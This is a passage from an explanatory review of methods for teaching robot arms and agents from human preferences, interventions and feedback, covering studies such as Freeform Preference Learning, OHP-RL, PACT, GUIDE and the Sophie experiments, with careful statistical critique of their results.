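The policy also receives the scores as text. It starts as π0.5, a pretrained model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. During training, the instruction for each recorded attempt includes its score on every quality, measured in standard deviations from the average. If attempts average 4 for smoothness with a standard deviation of 2, an attempt that scored 7 gets "smooth: 1.5". After training, the user writes high scores into the instruction to get good behaviour. The researchers can repeat the cycle by running the new policy, comparing its attempts and training both models again.

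### The people behind 41 names

For the toast task, the trainers wrote their own qualities to judge. They compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave 1,477 judgements under 41 names. Most of this variety is in the wording, although Torne and colleagues take it as a sign that people use a wide range of criteria. The 41 names fall into six topics, and the policy needed only five qualities. Plating quality, hygiene and speed each have between 283 and 288 mentions, or about one per pair, so the trainers mostly judged the same things each time.

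The other three real tasks had fixed lists of qualities to judge, but the trainers focused on different qualities as the arm improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, they first judged whether each fold happened, and later judged wrinkles and alignment. Judging several qualities per pair of videos also saved time, because watching the videos takes longer than answering. The trainers gave separate judgements 1.85 times as fast as overall ones.

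Three of the four authors collected the data and preferences for the real tasks, and the study mentions no outside trainers. This matters more for Freeform Preference Learning than for methods with a fixed question, because its trainers also decide what to ask. People who designed the reward model know which qualities it can score from video. A newcomer might ask about something the cameras can't show, such as how hard the gripper squeezes, or about a quality that hardly differs between recordings.

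### Four tasks on a real arm

Torne and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm, a common research model with seven joints. Besides plating toast and folding shorts, the arm had to set a table with two plates, cutlery and a cup, and put a cube into whichever of three bowls the user chose. The researchers collected 239 to 325 pairs of attempts per task.

To check whether judging the qualities separately helped, they also trained policies on overall preferences. One version used the same number of pairs, and the other used about the same number of judgements, which meant watching roughly five times as many pairs for the toast and the table. For the shorts, matching the number of judgements would have taken too long, so they spent more time on the overall judgements instead. The results table shows success rates in per cent.

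| What the policy learned from | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Demonstrations and successful attempts | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| Overall preferences, same number of pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| Overall preferences, similar number of judgements | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| Freeform preferences | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

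The freeform policies outscored the next best method by 38 points on average. Collecting more overall judgements barely helped, so the advantage came from the kind of judgement, not the amount.

The cube task inflates the freeform policy's lead. A user of that policy can choose a bowl by giving it a high score, but the other policies don't allow this. With three bowls, putting the cube in one at random succeeds a third of the time, which was also imitation's success rate. Without the cube task, the lead is still 33 points.

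Training on overall preferences did worst on the toast task, where the qualities conflict most. On the table task, policies trained on success or failure learned where the plates belong but often dropped them. A check of only the plates' final positions would not count dropping them as a failure.

The people who gave the overall judgements presumably also expected those judgements to work badly. This may not have affected their answers, but the comparison would have been more convincing with outside trainers who didn't know its purpose.

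### How far 20 trials can go

Each of these success rates comes from only about 20 trials. The standard error of a success rate p measured over n trials is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error of the success rate measured over 20 trials is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.112, or about 11 percentage points. The difference between two such policies has a standard error of about 16 points, because both measurements are uncertain. One policy would have to beat the other by about 31 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Halving the error takes four times as many trials, and someone has to unfold the shorts after each trial.

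The freeform policy's lead on the shorts is uncertain. It succeeded 55 per cent of the time against 30 for the next best, and the standard error of that 25-point difference is about 15 points. Its leads of 40 points on the toast and 38 on the cube are about 2.7 times their standard errors, so they are hard to attribute to chance. The errors on the table task are much smaller than 20 pass-or-fail trials could give, so its score probably includes partial credit for each item.

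Averaging over four tasks reduces the uncertainty, and the overall lead of 38 points has a standard error of about 6. That error covers only chance variation between trials. The result might also change if the researchers retrained the policy or if someone else gave the preferences, and running more trials of the same policy would not show by how much.

### Nearly a tie in simulation

Torne and colleagues also ran two simulated tasks, where overall preferences did almost as well as separate ones. In the first, the arm had to put a piece of bread and a can into the correct boxes, in the correct order, without dropping them. In the second, it had to put a nut on the right-hand peg of two as fast as possible. The table compares the two methods when both had a similar number of judgements.

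| | Overall preferences | Freeform preferences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, bread and can | 79% | 84% | 5 points |
| Simulated, nut on the right peg | 95% | 100% | 5 points |
| Real, average of four tasks | 34% | 75% | 41 points |

Across three training runs, the 5-point difference on the bread and can is smaller than the standard error of either figure. A researcher who had measured success only in simulation could reasonably have concluded that separate qualities weren't worth the effort.

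In the peg task, the demonstrations included fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The freeform policy combined the speed of the former with the target of the latter, placing the nut on the right peg in about 253 time steps, while the policy trained on overall preferences took 392.

The study did not test why the two methods were so much closer in simulation, and several explanations are possible:

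- The qualities may have conflicted less. In the bread-and-can task, the trainer judges whether each object reaches its box, whether it falls and whether the order is right, and all of these are part of success. An attempt that does better on one is seldom worse on another for a good reason. The toast task has real conflicts.
- The simulated policies received exact positions. If an overall preference turned on whether the can fell, the reward model could find that in the can's coordinates. On the real arm it had to pick out the reason from small camera pictures, which is harder when the answer doesn't say what to look for.
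- A program may have given the simulated answers. Torne and colleagues do not say who or what labelled those pairs. A program that compares attempts by a fixed formula never hesitates between hygiene and neatness, so its overall preferences would be much more consistent than a person's.
- The models also differed. In simulation, the reward model had a separate output for each quality and did not read text, and the researchers trained both networks from scratch.

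The tasks also differed, so the 36-point change in the method's advantage does not measure the simulation gap alone. Having the same people judge the bread-and-can task both in the simulator and on a real table would remove most of these differences.

The simulated results show more clearly which parts of the method matter. When Torne and colleagues kept the freeform reward model but averaged its scores and used them only to weight the examples for imitation, success on the bread-and-can task fell from 84 to 18 per cent. A policy that received scores based only on success and speed had a success rate of 17 per cent. On this task, the method needed both preferences and a policy that takes scores as input, while scoring qualities separately added little.

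Torne and colleagues also say that only the freeform policy could do well at both the original peg task and its opposite, putting the nut on the left peg. That is true for speed, but the policies trained on overall preferences also succeeded 96 or 97 per cent of the time on the left peg. A single score has a high end and a low end, which is presumably enough to choose between two pegs, but it is not enough to choose among three bowls.

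### Taking over as a way of answering

Freeform Preference Learning collects people's answers to its questions after the arm has finished. Two other methods from 2026 use no questions and treat each human intervention as a preference for the person's action over the one the policy proposed.

This requires no extra supervision, since someone has to supervise a real arm anyway. But it loses the main attraction of training by judgement, because the person now has to be able to steer the arm. Trainers in both studies steered it with a 3D mouse, a knob that they pushed, pulled and twisted.

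Both studies compare their method with HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine published in 2025. HIL-SERL stores interventions with the arm's own experience and learns from both by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a task reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

### OHP-RL and the preference gate

People don't always choose the best action when they intervene, and a policy that always copied them could never outperform them. *OHP-RL* therefore adds a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the person's preference affects the policy in each situation.

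Where the person has intervened, the program compares the expected future reward of her action, Q(s, a_person), with that of an action the current policy would choose. The gate's target is

1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(s, a_person) − Q(s, a_policy)))).

If the person's action is worth 0.9 and the policy's is worth 0.4, the target is 0.62. If the policy later learns an action also worth 0.9, the target drops to 0.5, and it falls further if the policy's action becomes better than the person's. Since success is worth only 1 point, the target stays roughly between 0.27 and 0.73. In situations the arm handled without help, training pushes the gate towards 0.

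Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards actions with higher expected reward. The preference also moves it towards the person's action and away from the rejected one, with a strength proportional to the gate.

The experiments used a Franka arm to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag, which changes shape when the gripper picks it up. After training, each policy had to succeed without help.

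| Method | How it uses interventions | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Imitates them | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | Stores them with the arm's own experience | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | Keeps the policy close to an imitation of them | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| HACO | Learns from them and ignores the task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP, modified | Builds them into its estimates of future reward | 100% | 32% | 34% |
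| *OHP-RL* | Pulls the policy towards them through the gate | 100% | 70% | 68% |

The percentages are all even numbers, which would fit 50 trials per policy. If so, the 24-point lead on the ball is probably real, but the 2-point lead over SILRI on the sandbag is a difference of one trial, too small to be evidence of anything. HACO's failure suggests a limit of learning from interventions. They show which of two actions is better at one moment, but not what the task is, and someone who takes over for a few seconds may never demonstrate the rest of it.

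The bell-pressing task shows what an intervention can add to a task reward. Pressing the bell from above is safe, but an arm that comes from the side can tip it over. Without the preferences, the policy learned to reach the button quickly and often moved sideways close to it. A successful press earns the same reward from either direction, so the task reward favors the safer approach only through the occasional failure.

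When the researchers replaced the gate with a constant 0.5, success at pressing the bell fell from 100 to 76 per cent, although the learned gate also averaged about 0.5. Another version set the gate's target to 0.5 wherever the person had intervened and 0 elsewhere. It succeeded every time but took 3.0 seconds per press instead of 2.4. On this easy task, most of the benefit came from weakening the person's influence where the arm could manage alone, and comparing the two actions only made the arm faster.

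A more practical test measured the effect of crude interventions. The person only moved the arm away from danger, whereas in the main experiment she moved it back near the path it should have followed. Success on the sandbag task fell from 66 to 30 per cent with SILRI, which imitates the interventions, and from 68 to 52 per cent with *OHP-RL*. The preference behind an intervention can be correct even when the action is a poor example to imitate. Backing away from the sandbag is better than crushing the gripper into it, but an arm that imitates backing away will never pick up the bag.

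The trainer took over less often as training went on and, on the bell task, less often than with the other methods. The study describes the trainer only as a human operator and reports no outside participants.

### PACT and praise for mistakes

Liu and colleagues address a different problem, which arises when a person corrects a robot partway through a task. Suppose an arm approaches a slot at the wrong angle, a person takes over and straightens the block, and the attempt succeeds. Reinforcement learning passes credit for the success back to every earlier step, including the bad approach that made the person step in. Their method, PACT (Preference-calibrated Actor-Critic Training), removes some of that credit.

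To find the mistake, the program first uses a small network trained on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. The training assumes that each demonstration progresses evenly. If the estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps before an intervention, the program marks the start of a bad stretch. The stretch ends when the estimate has begun to rise steadily again, or at the intervention.

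The intervention then determines how much credit to remove. If the program assigns a higher value to the policy's action than to the person's, this contradicts her preference, and the difference becomes a penalty. Otherwise there is no penalty. For example, if the policy's action has a value of 0.8 and the person's 0.6, the penalty is 0.2 at the end of the bad stretch, about 0.045 in the middle and 0.01 at the start, because later steps are more likely to have caused the intervention. PACT combines this penalty with training the policy directly towards the person's actions.

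Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on a six-joint arm. Each cell shows HIL-SERL first and PACT second. The intervention rate is the share of training steps in which the person was steering.

| Task | Success rate | Intervention rate | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press down a toaster handle | 85 → 95% | 44 → 19% | 23 → 21 |
| Insert a block into a matching hole | 73 → 90% | 45 → 33% | 52 → 30 |
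| Pick out a banana from other food | 67 → 95% | 36 → 26% | 75 → 47 |
| Put an aubergine on a plate | 55 → 70% | 55 → 37% | 111 → 95 |
| Move a part from one peg to another | 10 → 62.5% | 56 → 47% | 143 → 122 |
| Average | 58 → 82.5% | 47 → 32% | 81 → 63 |

If the steering was spread evenly over the training time, the person steered for about 24 minutes per task with PACT and 40 with HIL-SERL. That is a worthwhile reduction, but on the hardest task she still steered for almost half of the training steps. At that rate she is doing much of the task herself, so a trainer has to be able to do it. She also has to watch the arm the rest of the time.

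Both parts of the method raised the success rate on the block task. After 30 minutes, the rate was 90 per cent with the full method, 80 per cent without the direct pull towards the person's actions, and 60 per cent without the correction of credit.

PACT's correction appears to work by pushing the value estimates for bad stretches too low. Compared with the reward the arm went on to earn, HIL-SERL overestimated the value of these stretches by about 0.06 on average, while PACT underestimated it by about 0.10. PACT's estimates were less accurate on four of the five tasks. This may do no harm, because an arm that undervalues its mistakes avoids them. It could be a problem if the progress network marks a useful movement as a mistake, and Liu and colleagues warn that repetitive or backward movements can cause errors in its output.

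HIL-SERL was the only competing method tested against PACT, so the results don't show whether PACT would beat *OHP-RL* or SILRI. Comparing results across the two studies wouldn't answer this either, because they used different arms and tasks. Liu and colleagues do not identify their operators or mention any outside participants.

### Interventions that change the reward

Other new methods use people's help to improve the reward. A pretrained reward model can give wrong rewards when the robot or camera angle is new to it, as RoboReward did in another laboratory. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) keeps adjusting such a model during training, based on a person's interventions. On six real tasks, this reduced human effort by 28 per cent compared with strong alternatives.

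*EvoHIL* (2026) addresses the simpler program that decides whether an attempt has succeeded. Researchers usually train this program before the arm starts practising and don't update it afterwards, so any mistake in it lasts throughout training. *EvoHIL* uses the person's confirmations only to update this program as the arm practises. The researchers tested the method on six tasks with two kinds of robot.

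*BEE* (2026) is closer to PACT, since it also stores both what the robot proposed and what the person did. A separate network learns the difference between the two to predict how a person would adjust a new proposal. On three real tasks, this method had the highest success rate and needed the fewest interventions.

### When the trainer takes over late

All these methods depend on when the person steps in. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) tested the effect of late interventions on a simulated humanoid robot, using a program as the expert to control the delay exactly. With equal amounts of intervention data, policies scored 4,165 on the task reward when the expert stepped in early, 3,714 after a moderate delay and 3,343 after a long one.

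Late interventions teach a robot to recover from mistakes, but not to avoid them. A driver who grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree shows how to swerve, but not how to stay on the road. Similarly, if the person waits until the gripper is pressing against the side of the bell, her correction would show that backing off is better than pushing, but the arm still wouldn't learn to approach from above.

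An obvious remedy is to treat everything shortly before an intervention as bad. But if the delay varies, a short window misses the original mistake and a long one condemns many harmless actions. Zhu and colleagues instead ask the expert afterwards how late each intervention was, on a scale from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The program uses these answers to decide which stretches of behaviour it can compare:

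- If an expert who was tolerating mistakes up to level 3 took over in one stretch, and an expert tolerating up to level 1 did not take over in another, the first stretch must have been worse.
- If the expert who took over was at level 1 and the one who didn't was at level 3, nothing follows. The second stretch may have been just as bad, with nobody paying attention.

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these comparisons into a penalty for each action, and the policy learns to avoid actions with high penalties while imitating the expert. Human experts tested this in three simulated driving tasks. On a busy motorway, 34 per cent of drives ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85 per cent when the policy only imitated the interventions. At a roundabout the rates were 24 and 36 per cent, and at a junction the difference was small. The motorway policy learned from more than 2,200 interventions,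 far more than anyone is likely to give a real arm. Zhu and colleagues do not say how many experts took part.

Nobody has yet run this test on a physical arm, but PACT and OHP-RL would probably respond to delay differently. PACT searches backward from the intervention for a drop in progress, so it can find a mistake made some time earlier. It would miss a mistake that looks like progress, and a sideways approach to the bell might well look like progress. OHP-RL compares actions only while the person is in control, so it would learn mainly about the recovery.

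Delay also makes human effort harder to measure in these studies. Zhu and colleagues noticed that their experts sometimes saw a mistake coming and waited to see whether the car would correct it. People may wait longer as they come to trust a robot, so the intervention rate can fall even if the policy hasn't improved. An operator who knows which method is running might also unintentionally wait longer with the new one. Longer waits could explain part of the drop in steering from 47 to 32 per cent, but not PACT's whole advantage, because its policies also succeeded more often in tests without human help.

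## What studies of the trainers themselves show

Studies of real robot arms seldom measure trainers' habits, such as how long they wait before stepping in, because the trainers are few and often the researchers themselves. Most of the evidence about how people teach comes from simulated tasks and computer games, where researchers can recruit dozens of outside participants and log every signal they give.

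### Praise for the next step

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. People gave feedback on a scale from −1 to 1 by dragging the mouse up for praise and down for criticism. They could also click on an object to show that the feedback was about it. Sophie learned by Q-learning, which used the number and ignored the click.

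Seventeen of the 18 trainers succeeded, but many didn't use the signal as the algorithm assumed. Although the instructions described the messages as feedback, 15 people praised the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. There was nothing to reward yet, so Thomaz and colleagues interpret the praise as telling her to use the object next. For eight people, fewer than half of the messages about objects were about the last object Sophie had used.

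TAMER, COACH and most scripted trainers are built on the assumption that a signal refers to something the robot has already done, and this result contradicts that assumption. Suppose the trainer of the ball-and-hoop arm presses "good" to mean "now open the gripper". The program credits the movement the arm has just made, which may have been a poor one. A better estimate of her reaction time won't help, because the action she means hasn't happened yet.

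One remedy is to give people a separate way to guide the robot. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a 2008 article by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that people who could send guidance as well as feedback taught Sophie more efficiently. Another is to let people judge what the robot is about to do. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* redesigned TAMER this way for the robot Nexi, so that a robot could learn to avoid a disaster without first causing one. SEED's trainers do something similar when they reject a proposed movement on screen.

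### More praise than criticism

On average, 69.8 per cent of the signals to Sophie were positive. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong, so improving behaviour can't fully explain this preference. Some said they believed Sophie would learn better from praise. Others may have given up on criticism because it had no visible effect.

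Later versions of the game addressed both possibilities. According to MacQuarrie, praise and criticism evened out when people could reward the robot separately from its surroundings, presumably because they then had a separate way to encourage it. In another version, Sophie undid her last action after criticism. People felt less ignored and Sophie learned faster, although undoing mistakes would probably speed up learning even if the trainer behaved as before.

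A rough calculation shows that the effect of this bias depends on the discount factor. People gave about 0.77 signals per action. If every signal had been at full strength, the average action would have received 0.77 × (0.698 − 0.302), or about 0.3 points. A robot that collected this forever would receive a discounted total of 0.3 / (1 − γ), which is 1.2 points at the discount factor of 0.75 that Thomaz and colleagues used, and 30 points at 0.99. A bonus of a few points for a finished cake would outweigh the total at 0.75 but not at 0.99.

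Scripted trainers usually don't share people's bias toward praise. The scripted trainer used to test DREF in simulation gave −1 to every movement below its standard. COACH can handle a generous trainer if the trainer is equally generous about every action in a given situation, but the overall share of praise doesn't show whether people are that consistent.

Thomaz and colleagues found that the number of feedback signals per action rose over the first three quarters of training. They had expected it to fall as the novelty wore off. In interviews, people said they had realised that their feedback was working, even though Sophie didn't react at once. Many had also tried clicking on objects but stopped when they realised, correctly, that it made no difference. This supports Knox and Stone's suspicion that trainers adapt to the algorithm they are training, whereas a scripted trainer that computes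 its answers from a fixed reward does not.

### You get what you measure

It seems sensible to show trainers what the program has learned if they are trying to work that out. Li, Whiteson and colleagues tested this with TAMER and Tetris in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*. They recruited 70 people over the internet, who could train for as long as they liked over seven days, and analysed the 51 who trained a program properly. One group saw only the game, another also saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game, and a third saw a bar chart of the program's uncertainty about each move.

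The program calculated its uncertainty about a board as 0.55d₁ + 0.3d₂ + 0.15d₃, where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the three most similar boards the trainer had already judged, nearest first. Any signal about an unfamiliar board therefore lowered the uncertainty bar for similar boards, even if the trainer pressed a key at random.

| Display | People | Training time, compared with no display | Feedback, compared with no display | Lines cleared per game afterwards |
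|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | – | 927 |
| Lines cleared | 16 | 2.2 times more | 1.7 times more | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 1.3 times more | 3.9 times more | 645 |

Both displays made people work harder. Li and colleagues also conclude that the performance display improved the programs and the uncertainty display made them worse, but their evidence is weak. Neither group's score differed significantly from the score of the group with no display, and chance alone would produce gaps this large about a quarter of the time.

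Li and colleagues do offer a believable mechanism. In the recorded feedback from the group with no display, they added random praise or criticism to a quarter of the moves the trainer had left unjudged. Programs trained on this altered feedback played about as badly as those from the uncertainty group, so random extra feedback would be enough to explain the lower score, if people really gave it. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Knox and others, in which the program was designed to play worse whenever feedback became rare. People responded with more feedback, and the programs performed worse.

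Methods that ask for feedback where the program is uncertain assume that the answers will be as good as any other feedback. This is true of a scripted trainer, which answers the same way whatever is on the screen, but a person may start answering in order to make a bar on the screen go down. DREF also uses uncertainty to choose when to ask for feedback, but its trainers could decline to answer, and they rated the experience highly.

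Li and colleagues also looked for effects of personality. Among people who saw the uncertainty chart, those who scored higher on empathy trained worse programs, with a correlation of −0.73. But this was one of 24 correlations they calculated from 38 questionnaires, and a few strong ones would turn up by chance.

### Fifty trainers and three games

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) studied 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks. Each trained agents in three computer games: bowling, searching a maze for treasure, and chasing an opponent through a maze. None involved handling objects with an arm.

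Each trainer gave a continuous score between −1 and 1 by moving a mouse pointer over a window, so they never had to stop and choose a key. After ten minutes the trainer stopped, and a network trained on their scores supplied the feedback for another ten minutes.

GUIDE adds the person's score to the game's reward and uses a discount factor of 0.99. This is close to the combination with which Mountain Car agents learned never to reach the top. It is probably safe in the mazes because the game subtracts 1 point at every step. Even with constant full praise, an agent that stalls nets zero, while one that reaches the treasure gets 10 points. A task without a time penalty would lack this protection.

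In the two maze games, human feedback raised success rates by up to 30 per cent compared with the same learning algorithm without feedback. That figure is for the 15 trainers who scored best on a set of cognitive tests, but the average across all 50 was also well above the algorithm without feedback. GUIDE beat a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous movement by up to 40 percentage points. GUIDE had some advantage in that comparison because it also used the game's reward, while Deep TAMER learned from human feedback alone. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

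Before the training, participants took the cognitive tests, which measured reaction time, judging alignment by eye, predicting where a moving ball would go, recognising a maze from a video, mentally rotating shapes, and mentally fitting them together. People with better overall scores trained better agents, and the two shape tests were the best predictors. The relationship is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but its strength can't be determined because the paper gives a correlation coefficient of 7.522, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

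Most experiments with scripted trainers treat trainers as interchangeable, or give them all the same error rate. GUIDE's results contradict that assumption, at least for games. They don't show that spatial ability itself makes someone a good trainer, because people who do well on spatial tests may also have played more video games.

Part of the difference may come from the algorithm. Zhang, Ji and colleagues tried the games themselves and chose a fixed delay between an action and its score of two seconds in bowling and one second in the mazes. The data hold about two scores per second, so if a trainer takes 1.5 seconds to respond in a maze, the program attaches her score to the action after the one she meant. In the chasing game, where the scene changes fastest, trainers who reacted more quickly tended to produce better agents. Measuring each person's delay before training might improve the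 results of some trainers who seem bad.

### Turning drifting scores into comparisons

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused these 50 people's scores to test whether a better reward model could take over when the person stopped scoring. They had noticed that the same person often gave very different scores to similar-looking behaviour. They attribute this to rising standards, with trainers at first praising an agent for exploring and later expecting it to head for the goal. That would fit COACH's assumption that people judge improvement. But inattention could also explain the different scores, as could differences in behaviour that matter to a person but hardly change the image.

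An invented example shows how rising standards can mislead a network that predicts scores:

| | Score in minute 1 | Score in minute 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Exploring | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The trainer prefers exploring to stalling in both the first minute and the ninth. But if nine of the ten examples of stalling come from the first minute and nine of the ten examples of exploring come from the ninth, stalling averages a score of 0.21 and exploring averages −0.01, so the network learns to reward stalling.

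Ji and Chen avoid this by comparing scores only with others given at nearly the same time:

1. The program takes ten consecutive clips, covering five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs.
2. In each pair, the clip with the higher score counts as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range, the pair counts as a tie.
3. The window moves forward by one clip and the program repeats the process.
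4. A reward model learns from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.

Ten minutes of feedback contain about 1,200 scores. Pairing each score with the nine that follow it gives nearly 10,800 comparisons. These pairs add no information to the scores, but they leave out misleading comparisons between scores from minute 1 and scores from minute 9.

This method beat GUIDE in all three games when it used feedback from the 15 people who had done best on the cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Comparing scores given within five seconds of each other corrects for slow changes in a trainer's standards, but not for errors that vary from moment to moment.

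Ji and Chen's second method trains a separate reward model for each of the 50 trainers, and the models then vote on every pair of clips. If 35 models rate the first clip higher, 10 rate the second higher and 5 rate them equal, the first clip's share of the vote is (35 + 2.5) / 50 = 0.75. A final reward model learns to predict these shares. This method did best overall, and in both mazes it beat a reward designed by experts. Training a single model on everyone's comparisons worked better than voting in bowling but worse in the mazes.

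The votes also cast some doubt on the idea that low-scoring trainers simply gave bad feedback. The 15 people with the lowest cognitive scores made up 30 per cent of the group, and their models supplied between 29 and 30 per cent of the winning votes in each game. Models voting more or less at random would have supplied a clearly smaller share, so these models evidently voted for much the same behaviour as the others.

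Voting assumes that people want the same thing and differ only in their mistakes. That is reasonable when everyone is looking for the same treasure. When trainers want different things, such as a fast arm or a gentle one, voting still selects what the majority wants. This reward model also took 50 people to produce, so the approach doesn't help someone training a robot alone at home.

### Practice, and knowing what the robot knows

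There is little evidence that trainers improve with practice. SEED's second attempts went better than its first, but there were only six runs. The Sophie experiment recorded how much feedback people gave, which is a poor measure of its quality. In Li and colleagues' study, the Tetris programs stopped improving after about 600 moves, though the longest training ran to about 20,000. TAMER's simple predictor may have reached its limit by then, so this doesn't show that the people had stopped learning. A better test would have each person train several new robots in a row with the same algorithm.

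There is more evidence about telling trainers what the robot has learned. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027), released in August 2026 ahead of its conference, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. For each comparison, the trainers built two arrangements themselves and marked one as better.

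A trainer who chooses the pairs to compare can teach a robot faster than one who answers its questions. The answer to a question the robot chose gives at most one bit of information on average, whereas a trainer who knows the right arrangement can choose a pair that rules out three quarters of the possibilities, which gives −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. But she has to know what the robot has already learned, or she will waste turns repeating it.

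To make this difficult, Mirenzi and Admoni had each person take turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they could not see. In some rounds, the robot first showed a pair of arrangements to indicate what it had learned. The pair either summarized the robot's current estimate or corrected whatever the trainer was most likely to have wrong. The program chose corrections on the assumption that people keep track of their own lessons exactly as it does.

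The robot's final estimate was closer to the truth with corrections than with no message. The average gain was 0.30 times the standard deviation of the gains across people (the effect size). If those gains follow a normal distribution, corrections would improve the estimate for about 62 people in 100.

Corrections also did better than summaries on this measure, with an effect size of 0.24, but the final estimate includes what the second teacher taught. In the person's own turns alone, corrections still led to more progress than no message, but their advantage over summaries shrank to 0.07, which could easily be chance. People seem to teach slightly better when they know what the robot has learned. It is unclear whether the message has to be tailored to the trainer.

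In simulation, a program with perfect knowledge of the learner needed about half as many rounds as a robot that asked its own questions. The human study can't confirm this advantage for real people, because Mirenzi and Admoni don't analyse its sessions in which the robot asked the questions.

One study suggests that people give more useful demonstrations when the robot tells them which goal its existing examples neglect. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had 12 people show a real Franka arm how to carry a mug while keeping it upright, low over the table, and away from a laptop and from people. The arm's existing examples neglected one of these goals. When the robot named that goal before asking for more demonstrations, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when people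 watched the arm carry the mug first.

Apparently, watching the arm didn't show people what was missing. This counts against the assumption that a trainer who sees the robot's behaviour will know what it needs to learn. The researchers had chosen the neglected goal, so the robot's explanation was always correct, but a robot in use would sometimes name the wrong goal. The program also gave extra weight on the named goal to demonstrations that followed an explanation. The benefit may also differ for people who only judge.

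### Who took part

The people in these studies are mostly young or used to computers. Sophie's trainers rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7, which Thomaz and colleagues consider above average. Of Mirenzi and Admoni's 101 participants, 73 said they were under 35 and two said they were 65 or older. The researchers excluded five people who took more than 100 minutes. Merker and colleagues' participants were 28.5 years old on average and had moderate experience with robots.

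Li and colleagues had a more varied group, aged 19 to 63 and including at least eight people who couldn't program. But they dropped 19 of their 70 recruits because they had either never started training or come back under the wrong ID and trained more than one program. People who struggle with computers may well be overrepresented among those dropped.

These samples are most likely to miss older people and people who have difficulty moving, who have more to gain than most from a robot arm at home. In GUIDE, where trainers give scores with a mouse pointer, a tremor would make the scores noisier, and slow reactions would match them to the wrong actions. Excluding the slowest participants makes such problems harder to notice.

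The researchers also told everyone what to teach, whether baking a cake, clearing lines or copying a table setting from a picture. This let them measure how well people teach, but it left out people who are still deciding what they want. For example, someone teaching a robot to hand over a cup "the way I like it" may not know what she prefers until she sees the robot do it wrong.

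## Whether the robot behaves as people want, as judged by people

A success rate measures whether a robot did a task, not how it did it. Suppose a robot hands someone a cup in ten attempts out of ten, but always holds it by the rim, where the person will drink. Its success rate is 100 per cent, even though the person would rather fetch the cup themselves. Care, smoothness and naturalness have no agreed score, so people have to judge them.

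A programmer can measure parts of these qualities. One measure of smoothness is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. But the programmer still has to decide how much smoothness matters relative to speed. Suppose one movement takes 3 seconds and has 10 units of jerk, and another takes 4 seconds and has 4 units. If a movement's score is its time plus c times its jerk, and lower is better, the fast movement is better when c is below 1/6 and the smooth one is better when c is above it. A scripted trainer using this formula could answer 10,000 comparisons, but the robot would learn only the programmer's choice of c. The comparisons would not show whether people would choose a different value or care about something the formula leaves out.

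### Backflips

The best-known behaviour that people have taught this way is a backflip. Christiano and colleagues taught it to a simulated one-legged robot in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. They also used 800 comparisons to teach a simulated running robot to move forward on one leg.

They gave the feedback themselves and published videos as evidence, without a score. A reward for backflips did exist, although they considered it unclear how to write a suitable one. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a reward, credited to Christiano and colleagues, that is higher the more often the robot flips in a given time. A program can therefore count flips, but it would need another rule to prefer a graceful flip to a clumsy one.

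Kim and colleagues used Preference Transformer to teach the same robot a double backflip with 300 comparisons, in three rounds of 100. This is harder because the robot looks much the same upside down in its first rotation as in its second. A reward model based only on the current moment can't distinguish the two rotations, and the robot trained with such a model failed to learn the double backflip. Preference Transformer's reward depends on what happened earlier, so it can take into account how many times the robot has turned.

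The researchers again acted as the trainers and presented pictures and video as evidence. Anyone can count the rotations and confirm that the robot turned twice, but this doesn't establish how good other people would think the flip looked. Kim and colleagues ran a more careful comparison in their maze tasks, where evaluators chose between attempts without being told which reward model had trained each robot. However, the evaluators were still the researchers, who might recognise a method from the way its robots moved.

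### A drone and the person who wrote its reward

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, measured how far a hand-written reward differs from a person's judgement when the task is to fly a small drone in continuous vertical loops. Their reward adds points for speed along the circle, up to a limit, and subtracts points for drifting sideways out of the loop and for abrupt motor commands.

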